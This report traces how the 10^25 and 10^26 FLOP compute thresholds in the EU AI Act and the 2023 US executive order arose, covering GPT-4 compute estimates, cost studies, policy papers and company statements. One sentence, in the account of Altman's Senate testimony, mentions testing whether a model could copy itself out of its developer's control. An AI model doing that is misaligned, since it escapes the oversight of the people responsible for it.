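GPT-4 is the most important entry for the history of the thresholds, and its compute estimate is one of the least certain. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training compute, though it disclosed in its technical report that training finished in August 2022.

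The missing details came from leaks. On 10 July 2023, sixteen weeks before President Biden signed the executive order, Patel and Wong (2023) published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* for subscribers to the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis. It described how OpenAI had built the model, based on "many sources" that the introduction did not name. Leaked figures also circulated in online posts, including *GPT-4 Tokens*, which gives about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% of their peak speed.

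With those inputs, the hardware method gives the total in three steps:

1. At 312 trillion FLOP/s each, 25,000 A100s have a combined peak of 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.
2. At 34% utilisation, the middle of the leaked range, they perform 2.65 × 10^18 operations a second.
3. Ninety-five days is 8.2 million seconds, which gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The low ends of both ranges give 1.9 × 10^25, and the high ends give 2.4 × 10^25. The total in the leaked post is 2.15 × 10^25. Epoch, which also worked from reported hardware and training time, records 2.1 × 10^25.

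The narrow range is misleading because it assumes the leak is true. When TIME magazine charted the order's threshold against Epoch's data, it gave a margin of error of about a factor of two for most models and about five for recent models with undisclosed details, such as GPT-4. A factor of five either way gives GPT-4 a range of 4.2 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^26, which includes both legal thresholds. Epoch's guide to its methods allows for even more uncertainty, listing GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, with a 90% interval of about 31 times in either direction. That label describes whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so it may exaggerate the doubt about compute alone.

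Three checks give more confidence in the estimate. If the leaked chip count and dates are right, GPT-4 cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP, since 25,000 A100s running at full speed for 100 days would perform only 6.7 × 10^25. For the total to be under 10^25, the chips would have had to run at less than 16% of their peak, about half the reported rate. Inflection, a rival developer, also said that its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks Inflection-2.5 took at least 10^25 FLOP, because the weaker model before it had, and this would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 or more. Epoch also extrapolated from GPT-3 in 2020, assuming that compute grew four or five times a year, and got 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 for the largest model of March 2023.

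So GPT-4 was probably above 10^25 and almost certainly below 10^26, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could prove either.

### How long until someone reached 10^26

A scaling law tells a developer what more compute will buy. It contains no dates and no companies, so it cannot tell a legislator whether a given threshold would cover ten existing models or none. The datasets could. Here is how they placed the largest models of the period:

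| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Model size and data |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Leaked hardware details |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details and test scores |

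They also supplied a growth rate, and with it a rough date. To go from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26, compute has to grow fivefold. At four times a year that takes

ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.16 years

or about 14 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the frontier would have reached the American threshold around May 2024, seven months after the order. The other published growth rates move the date by several months:

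| Growth per year | Basis | Time from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems | 23 months |
| 3.3× | Epoch AI, since 2018, with the AlphaGo systems | 16 months |
| 4× | Epoch AI, low end of its summary | 14 months |
| 5× | Epoch AI, high end of its summary | 12 months |
| 11.5× | OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 8 months |

The people who drafted the order could have seen only the first and last of these rates, along with Epoch's earlier estimate of about fourfold growth a year for notable models in general. Any of these would have supported the same broad conclusion, that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of every known model and that somebody would probably reach it within two years.

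The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so training compute grew five times a year between the two models, at the top of Epoch's range. The trend was about right, but the threshold was crossed later than forecast because companies release very large models rarely and in big steps. A forecast of when a model will first cross a threshold should probably allow an extra year for this.

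### What the frontier cost

Compute estimates can also be converted into costs, from which a legislator can tell what kind of organisation a threshold would reach. Epoch AI published a study of training costs from 2009 to 2022 and another of hardware trends, both listed in its *2023 Impact Report*. Heim and Koessler cite the hardware study for their figure that computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, an improvement of 39% a year. Even with that improvement, a fourfold increase in training compute over a year requires spending to grow about 2.9-fold.

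A more careful cost study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), came out after both thresholds had been agreed. It estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, though the hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. The first figure is much lower because it includes only the value the chips lost during the run, not their full price. By the study's method, chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones arrive. A cluster priced at $800 million when the A100 came out would have been worth roughly $455 million when GPT-4's training began in 2022, and would have lost about $38 million of that over the next 95 days. Electricity makes up most of the rest of the $40 million.

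The leaked post gives a third figure, $63 million, based on renting A100s at a dollar an hour. That implies 105 days of use, slightly more than the post reports. All three figures are for the same training run. A small company might be able to raise $63 million to rent chips, but very few could spend $800 million to own them, so a claim that a threshold affects only "the largest companies" depends on which cost the speaker means.

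Cottier and colleagues also estimated that the experiments, failures and fine-tuning behind a model take 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, and that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the full cost of development. The cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (interval 2.0 to 2.9). On that trend, the most expensive run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. They thought their estimates for individual models trained on ordinary chips could be about three times too high or four times too low.

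### How the data reached policymakers

Some of the routes by which the estimates spread are public. When Epoch AI introduced itself in 2022, it reported that Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had already featured the three-eras paper. Our World in Data, a website that publishes free charts on global problems, brought the estimates to readers well outside machine learning. In July 2023 a widely read paper on regulating frontier AI, led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cited Epoch's work. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, experts cited that paper in testimony to the US House and Senate. TIME's chart showed the public how the new threshold compared with existing models, but it came after the order and so can't have influenced it.

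In 2023 Epoch also held consultations and did joint work with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models, and the British department discussed Epoch's research in its paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Epoch's contact with the Joint Research Centre may have influenced the EU's threshold, since the EU settled on 10^25 that same year. But Epoch does not mention recommending a number to anyone, and a consultation on compute trends need not have covered thresholds.

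Some people also worked on both the data and the policy. Lennart Heim, second author of the three-eras paper and a founder of Epoch, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then led research on compute at RAND, an American policy research organisation. He later wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* with Koessler. The acknowledgements of the three-eras paper list Anderljung and Jack Clark, whom OpenAI had also thanked in 2018. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-founded the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research group on catastrophic risks. The group's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* recommended compute as something European regulators could track, because large clusters are hard to hide and only a few companies supply them. Because the community was so small, policy writers could easily find the data, and several papers citing the same figure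 may all rely on one estimate.

Epoch's published comments on the thresholds mostly concern which models they would cover. Soon after the order appeared, Epoch researchers examined the lower threshold set for biological models. They found one protein model above it and pointed out that the order left unclear how to treat models trained on mixed data or fine-tuned on biology. Epoch's clearest policy request that year was for disclosure of compute, made in "Please Report your Compute", an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine.

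### Missing models and missing risks

Few of the leading companies did so. Early entries in the database come largely from academic papers with full technical details, whereas many recent ones rely on leaks, remarks by executives and test scores. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Epoch started from a comment that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers nearly the whole gap between the two thresholds.

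In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have risen more than sixfold after Grok 4's release. Epoch's data don't show whether growth slowed, as it did briefly when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put more effort into post-training, or whether companies trained much larger models without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute.

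Epoch AI's list also omits models that companies keep for internal use, however large, because a model has to be known to count as notable. Epoch AI acknowledges that the list is incomplete even for public models. These omissions affect counts of models above a compute threshold more than estimates of the frontier, which depend on finding a handful of famous systems.

The database records what went into a model, but not how dangerous the model is. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of training compute, within a factor of about 1.5, yet AlphaGo Zero can only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, computer code and convincing fake news. The original transformer, the design behind nearly every later language model, used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of either. Someone arguing that models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations deserved special scrutiny could use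 the data to identify those models, but had to justify the scrutiny on other grounds.

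## Policy papers: what the threshold was meant to do

Policy researchers argued for scrutinising the largest models in a series of papers between 2021 and 2025. Only those published before the American order of 30 October 2023 could have influenced it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, mentioned 10^26 operations as a possible legal threshold almost four months before the order. Most of the detailed thinking about what such a threshold should achieve came afterwards, when papers could only explain or defend a number already in force.

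### Monitoring compute before anyone proposed a number

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that AI kept surprising governments, as with facial recognition and deepfakes, because governments did not measure it. They wanted governments to track test results, research papers, deployed systems and the inputs to AI development, of which compute was one of several. They cited OpenAI's 2018 count of training compute and the early scaling laws as signs that some progress was predictable, and thought that changes in inputs might give earlier warning than changes in performance.

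They did not say how much compute should trigger a duty, and some of the uses they suggested for the data had little to do with danger. For instance, if the cost of experiments rose tenfold or a hundredfold, a government could give academics larger grants. They also did not want governments to demand privileged access to companies' internal information. The 2023 order went further by making companies disclose training plans that outsiders could not otherwise see.

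*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) considered much stronger measures. It describes a system, modelled on nuclear inspections, for checking that companies and countries obey rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory, developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched the records. A government could then make developers report large runs or seek approval for them, and could ban the most dangerous ones.

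A sample rule in Shavit's paper applies to models trained with more than "X FLOPs", with no value given for X. Shavit left the principled choice of such numbers to future research, because scaling laws could not yet predict what a model would be able to do.

The figure of 10^25 operations appears in the paper as an estimate of what inspectors could manage. If the world had 10 million AI chips, each performing 3 × 10^15 operations a second, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any forbidden run of that size within 30 days of its end. That would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

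Smaller training runs use fewer chips, so they are harder to find. With 10 million H100s in the world, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 a year to catch runs of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, 77,000 for runs of 10^25, and 2.4 million for runs the size of GPT-3. A regulator who expects cheating therefore has a practical reason to choose a high threshold, even if smaller models are dangerous. Shavit did not propose 10^25 as a legal threshold.

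### The first mention of 10^26

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, including Whittlestone, Shavit and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They argued for regulating the most capable models before any harm occurs, because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and copies can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some form of enforcement, possibly including licences.

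Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate any broadly capable model that could pose a severe risk to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. This is hard to write into law because, if the rules cover development as well as release, a company has to know whether they apply before it has a model to test. In an appendix on legal definitions, they therefore looked for something a developer would know in advance.

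They wrote that one simple approach would be to assume that any foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) could have dangerous capabilities if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". Such a threshold would be objective, developers could tell beforehand whether they would cross it, and those that did could probably afford to comply. Later in the appendix, they used the same number to suggest that models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" could be exempt at first, so that academics and small developers would know for certain whether the rules applied to them.

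The first version of the paper, public by 6 July 2023, already contains the figure, so the figure did not come from the order. The fourth version alone would not show this, because it came out after the order.

Calling models above 10^26 operations potentially dangerous requires only that nobody can rule the danger out, while exempting every model below that line requires "no reasonable probability" that any of them is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model so far appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But GPT-4, the largest known model, had used only about 2 × 10^25 operations. The exemption would also have covered models using up to five times as many, a range in which nobody had tested a known model.

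A footnote puts the cost of 10^26 operations at nearly $100 million or more for compute alone, using estimates from Epoch AI and a second source. That is about 10^18 operations per dollar. The price helps justify the exemption, since few small developers could spend $100 million on compute. The paper does not state whether 10^26 was chosen for its price or the price was calculated afterwards.

A second appendix cites scaling laws as evidence that more compute gives models broader and deeper abilities, but Anderljung and colleagues did not derive the 10^26 threshold from those laws. They also addressed the argument that sudden jumps in ability are an illusion created by scoring. They replied that even if some smoother measure could have predicted a jump, forecasters often don't know in advance which measure to use. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem could be scored by how close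 the number is or by how many steps are mistaken, and the two measures lead to different forecasts.

They had no "definite recommendation", but suggested that a regulator could instead cover only models likely to exceed the most capable model already shown to be safe. If that model had been GPT-4, and capability were measured by training compute, the threshold in 2023 would have been about 2 × 10^25 operations. They noted that this approach also had a weakness, because a new model trained with less compute could still be more capable if it used a better algorithm or better data. Some of them preferred to define frontier development by its novelty, for example as training with more compute than any system already deployed.

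The appendix shows that policy researchers and company staff were already discussing 10^26 before the order, but not that the order's drafters took the number from them. 10^26 is also the first whole power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, so anyone who wanted a round number just beyond existing models could have chosen it independently.

### Explanations written after the order

In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues) explained why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can easily copy. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A government can also count chips and keep them from particular buyers, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Six of the paper's 19 authors had also worked on *Frontier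 AI Regulation*, so the two papers are not independent support for the same idea.

Sastry and colleagues described the order's threshold as "designed to capture future developments in AI". They added that the US government had typically learned of a new model only when its developer announced it publicly. By their account, the threshold was meant to give officials advance notice.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, is more explicit about the motive. It attributes the choice of 10^26 operations at least partly to novelty, since the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer and a model trained with 10^26 would be a step into "uncharted territory". This explanation matches the definition that some of Anderljung's co-authors had preferred, and it fits the data on existing models. But outside lawyers offered it a year later,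 and their evidence is the training compute of those models, not a statement from anyone who drafted the order.

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They compared training compute with other measures on six features that a regulator would want. The alternatives included tests of what the model can do and effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for improvements in algorithms.

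| Desired feature | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | More closely | Depends on the performance measure chosen |
| Easy to measure | Yes | No | No |
| Hard to evade | Yes | No | Depends on the performance measure chosen |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can verify it | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty |
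| Tracks the developer's spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does, but a company can choose the tests that suit it or train a model to do badly on them. Tests also come too late for rules about training itself. A compute threshold is harder to evade because a company that uses less compute usually gets a worse model, unless it has a better training method.

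Heim and Koessler concluded that a compute threshold should be an initial filter. Because compute is a crude measure, crossing the threshold should trigger duties that cost fairly little. The company should notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results should determine what protections are needed. The company might have to take some precautions immediately, but should be free to drop them if they prove unnecessary. They generally opposed using compute alone to decide which protections a company must keep, except when the threshold is so high that it would affect only a few rich companies.

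They pointed to similar filters in other areas of regulation. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they pose. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. Neither threshold is meant to determine how much harm a platform or contaminant causes.

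Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reached much the same view of thresholds. They also suggested that courts could consider compute under existing law, even without a threshold. In a negligence case, a judge might ask whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. The scaling laws give developers reason to expect more capable models from more compute, so a very large training run could count against them. If a company had publicly promised security to match its models' abilities, the amount of compute might also help show how much security it owed.

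### Above, at or below the frontier

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler set out three places where a regulator could put the line:

| Placement | Operations in 2024 | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | Concentrates on the few models with unknown abilities | May miss risky models that already exist |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | Lets governments check companies' claims about their best models | Covers models that may prove harmless |
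| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Leaves a wide margin of safety | Burdens the most developers and regulators for little known risk |

They placed the American threshold above the frontier and the European threshold at the frontier. They thought the EU's wording supported this, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with "the most advanced" models. They read that phrase as meaning whichever models are most advanced at the time, so the EU would have to keep changing its threshold.

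The ranges in the table were correct only for 2024. The largest known training run has since grown about tenfold, from 5 × 10^25 operations for Google's Gemini Ultra to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. If all three ranges moved up by the same factor, 10^26 would now be at the bottom of the frontier range and 10^25 at the bottom of the range below it. A fixed threshold can therefore come to serve a different purpose as training runs grow.

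### Five purposes and the levels they imply

Researchers have wanted compute thresholds to do at least five things. Each suggests a different number.

A threshold meant to give the government early notice of unprecedented models should be just above the largest existing model. A lower threshold would produce many reports about familiar systems. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this approach with American chemicals law, under which any substance missing from the government's list counts as new, whether or not it is dangerous. Similarly, a model would stop counting as frontier once regulators understood it well enough.

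A threshold meant to exempt small developers should be based on what they can afford. At 2023 prices, a training run of 10^26 operations clearly cost more than most start-ups and universities could pay. A run of 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million to $10 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level less clearly exempts them. A threshold with this purpose doesn't depend on whether a model is dangerous, and it should rise as computation gets cheaper.

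A threshold that triggers safety evaluations has to be low enough to catch the first dangerous model, preferably with room for error. Pistillo and colleagues report that post-training methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. If dangerous abilities normally appeared in models trained with 10^26 operations, a post-training gain equivalent to ten times more compute could produce them in a model trained with 10^25. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might allow a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future gains of this kind. On this reasoning, the threshold would be at or somewhat below the training compute of frontier models.

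A duty to protect a model from theft must apply before the results of those evaluations are available, because a thief could take the model during training and nobody could get every copy back. Compute is a suitable trigger for this duty because developers can estimate it in advance. A company also can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download, and someone else could continue training it until the total compute exceeded the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested minimal rules for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below a government's chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10^26, those rules would start at 10^25 or even 10^24.

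Licensing is the strictest of the five, since a company would need permission to release a model or even to train it. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues feared that licences would protect large companies from competition and give them too much influence over the regulator. Heim and Koessler argued as a general principle that stricter duties should, other things being equal, come with higher thresholds, which would put a licensing threshold above the frontier. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals with several tiers. In one American bill from 2024, developers of smaller models would register them and run standard tests, while developers of larger ones would need a permit. Some proposals add a ceiling above which almost nobody could train a model.

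Taken together, the two laws do not follow that principle. The American order required only reports at 10^26 operations, while the European Act requires evaluations, risk reduction and security measures at 10^25. Heim and Koessler still found both mostly consistent with their advice. In the EU's case, this was partly because a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and partly because the codes of practice, which had not yet been written, could adjust the protections to test results.

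### Reasons to raise or lower the number

The main reason to lower a threshold over time is that developers find better algorithms. A model trained with 10^25 operations using newer methods may be as capable as an older one that needed 10^26. The threshold may also have to fall if more people try to misuse AI, or if society is slow to build defences against misuse.

Regulators could raise the threshold as they gain experience. Heim and Koessler pointed out that governments regulate these models because they might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. If models of a certain size prove harmless, regulators can stop watching them and focus on larger ones. Better defences against cyberattacks or disease would also make a given level of capability less dangerous.

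Cheaper computation is another reason to raise the threshold, but it doesn't change how dangerous any one model is. The EU's Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that might require a new number. Heim and Koessler suspected a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips only allow more developers to train a model with 10^25 operations and do not make that model any more capable. Raising the threshold would spare those developers some work but increase the risk for everyone else.

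As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold lets increasingly capable models escape the rules. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those models, but it would also extend the rules to start-ups and universities that can now build them cheaply.

A rough calculation illustrates how far the aims diverge. Take a threshold of 10^26 in October 2023 and adjust it for three years so that one thing remains constant:

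| What remains constant | Assumption | Threshold in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of a model at the line | Better algorithms halve the compute needed every 9 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Cost of reaching the line | A dollar buys twice as much compute every 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Position relative to the largest known model | The line stays at 4.8 times the record | 2.4 × 10^27 |

The highest result is almost 400 times the lowest. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 9-month estimate for language models, and Heim and Koessler use the cost trend. The rates are uncertain, but a moderate error in any of them would not make the three results agree. Heim and Koessler warned that the first row is an upper limit on how far the threshold should fall, because society may become better at coping with capable models.

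### Ways of keeping the number current

The simplest approach is to put a number in the law and let officials change it. The American order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", and the EU's Act gives the European Commission a similar power. Heim and Koessler thought American officials should review the threshold at least every couple of months.

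American rule-making is slow. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, collect and answer public comments, and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, finalizing the text can take from several months to several years, and a White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Congress could speed this up by setting deadlines or by letting the agency collect comments after the rule takes effect.

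Congress would also need to state clearly that the agency may change the definition. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a doctrine that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A company could now challenge a new threshold more easily if the law only implied that the agency could set one.

The US has already had trouble with a computing threshold. In the 1990s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising the limit to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

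An automatic rule would avoid some of these delays. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that lowers the threshold as new models do better on standard tests, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues discussed defining the threshold in effective compute, such as 10^25 operations at 2023 algorithmic efficiency. Both methods are meant to keep the threshold at a constant level of capability, but they require agreement on how to measure progress in algorithms, which does not exist.

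Heim and Koessler mentioned setting the threshold at the compute used to train the largest model, or at a tenth of that amount. The threshold would then usually rise over time. Regulators would need reliable information about the largest model, which companies often withhold. A single enormous training run by one company could also raise the threshold enough to release its smaller rivals from the rules. Choosing an automatic formula therefore means choosing which purpose the threshold should serve. Heim and Koessler also wanted officials to be able to override the formula when they learned more about the risks.

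### Can one number serve all five purposes?

The obvious objection is that no single threshold can both spare small companies and catch the first dangerous model. A threshold high enough for the first aim may be too high for the second, and one low enough to leave a generous margin of safety will produce reports about models that nobody needs to worry about. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a related problem, which is that compute is a proxy for a proxy for risk, so a rule based on it can easily stop serving its original aim. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, became a prominent critic of compute thresholds in 2024.

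Heim and Koessler replied that critics expect too much of the threshold. It only has to select models for further scrutiny, so it doesn't have to measure their danger accurately. A company whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to report and test it, but can then drop any extra precautions. Regulators can also combine compute with other measures, such as the number of users, to catch models that are risky because so many people depend on them.

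This works well when the threshold catches too many models, but less well when it catches too few, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that specialised models can be dangerous with little compute, and that an improvement that needs little compute might unexpectedly make a general model much more capable. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission place a model in the systemic-risk class even if it used fewer than 10^25 operations. The American order's interim rule had no such provision, so for general-purpose models the operation count alone determined who had to report.

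Pistillo and colleagues proposed using several thresholds with different duties as a more direct solution. A government could ask for a brief notification at one level, require evaluations at another, and require permits only for the largest training runs. It could then adjust each threshold separately. For general-purpose models, the American order and the EU's Act each attached all their additional duties to a single threshold instead.

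## What AI developers told governments in 2023

While researchers debated what a compute threshold should do, companies that would have to comply with one were advising governments on which models to regulate. Between May and July 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all mentioned the scale of training as one way to identify those models, though they generally preferred to go by what a model can do. None of the company statements described here proposes a specific number of operations as the threshold.

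### "The easiest way to do it"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposed independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control.

Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that a law would have to define what it covered and told Altman to "take a stab at it". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman answered that the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, would be to "define a threshold of compute". The threshold would have to go up or down as developers found more efficient algorithms. Altman preferred to list the abilities that would make a model subject to licensing, which would be harder but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed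 for examples, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and to help create new biological agents.

OpenAI had already said that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", in a statement reprinted in *AI labs statements on governance* (2023). Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable.

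They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so GPT-4 would presumably have been exempt.

In June, OpenAI submitted its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) in response to a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications. The company noted that its methods needed "a unique scale of computing resources" and called this a promising basis for placing extra duties on "actors like us". For licences, it suggested a different test: whether a model was likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues included nearly the same test in their paper the following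 month.

Altman (2023) repeated this proposal to senators on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*. He said it was still an open question "precisely how to define such models" and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. OpenAI was already using compute, together with other evidence, to choose which of its own models needed extra review by a safety board. According to the same answers, these were generally models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, often because OpenAI had used far more compute to train them.

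### Compute first, capability later

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a clearer plan for using both measures. Its May 2023 policy blueprint, *Governing AI*, endorsed Altman's call for licences and described training compute as a "tractable proxy" for capability. Microsoft expected the proxy to become less reliable as algorithms improved, so it suggested that governments might start with a compute threshold, as "the best option on offer", and replace it with a capability threshold "in short order".

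Microsoft wanted to leave most existing models alone and regulate a small number at the frontier. Developers of these frontier models would notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and have outside experts test the models before release. Microsoft also proposed licences for the data centres that train or run these models, whose operators could report any use of compute large enough to suggest a major training run. The company offered its "specialized knowledge" to help governments define the threshold, but gave no number when discussing it.

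Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), also written for the NTIA, recommended that size and capability trigger different duties. Developers would confidentially register large training runs with their home government before starting them, listing the model's specifications, the computing equipment, the expected completion date and their safety plans. If test results exceeded an agreed level of risk and the safeguards were inadequate, the company would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

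Like Anthropic's proposal, the executive order used the size of a training run to decide who had to report, but not who could release a model. However, Anthropic's recommendations do not specify what size counts as "large", and the resemblance alone does not show that the order's drafters borrowed from Anthropic.

Google was less interested in a special regime for frontier models. The Microsoft blueprint quotes a white paper from the same month in which Google asked governments to "direct sectoral regulators to update existing oversight". In its NTIA comment, Google argued against creating a "Department of AI" and preferred that a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology advise existing regulators.

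On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. They defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition includes scale but sets the threshold by capability, so the threshold rises whenever a more capable model appears.

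| Statement | Month in 2023 | How to choose the models |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | May | Preferably by capability; compute would be easier |
| *Governance of superintelligence* | May | By capability, or by resources such as compute |
| *Governing AI* | May | By compute at first, then by capability |
| OpenAI's NTIA comment | June | Likely to be more capable than models shown to be safe; scale of computing a "promising basis" for extra duties |
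| Anthropic's NTIA comment | June | By size for registration, by test results for restrictions |
| Frontier Model Forum | July | More capable than the most advanced existing models |

The companies had practical reasons to be vague. They disagreed about what a regulator should do, and there were no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities. Proposing a specific number would also have revealed something about their plans. If a company proposed a threshold just above its next model, for example, competitors would learn roughly how large that model was.

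### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to share information about risks with governments, and to protect unreleased models from theft.

Commitments about particular models covered only generative models that were more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. The text's examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The companies therefore accepted no new testing duties for the models they were already selling. The text gave no measure of power or number of operations.

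The order's threshold of 10^26 operations could be read as a numerical version of this boundary. The same White House issued the order three months later and sought information on some of the same subjects, including red-team tests and protection against theft. The threshold also exceeded the training compute of every known model, and a number would have been easier to apply before training than "more powerful overall".

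This reading is an inference, and the boundary in the commitments doesn't closely match the order's threshold. Translated literally into compute, the commitments would have put the threshold just above GPT-4's training compute, at about a fifth of the order's figure. Gemini Ultra, which Google announced five weeks after the order, was arguably covered by the commitments because Google reported that it beat the previous best results on 30 of 32 standard tests. Yet its training took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, half the order's threshold. The commitments may explain why officials wanted a threshold above existing models, but not why they set it so far above them.

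### Company employees and the number 10^26

The closest link between the companies and 10^26 is the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which used the number as an example. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer or its research lab:

| Organisation | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho |
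| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere For AI | Sara Hooker |

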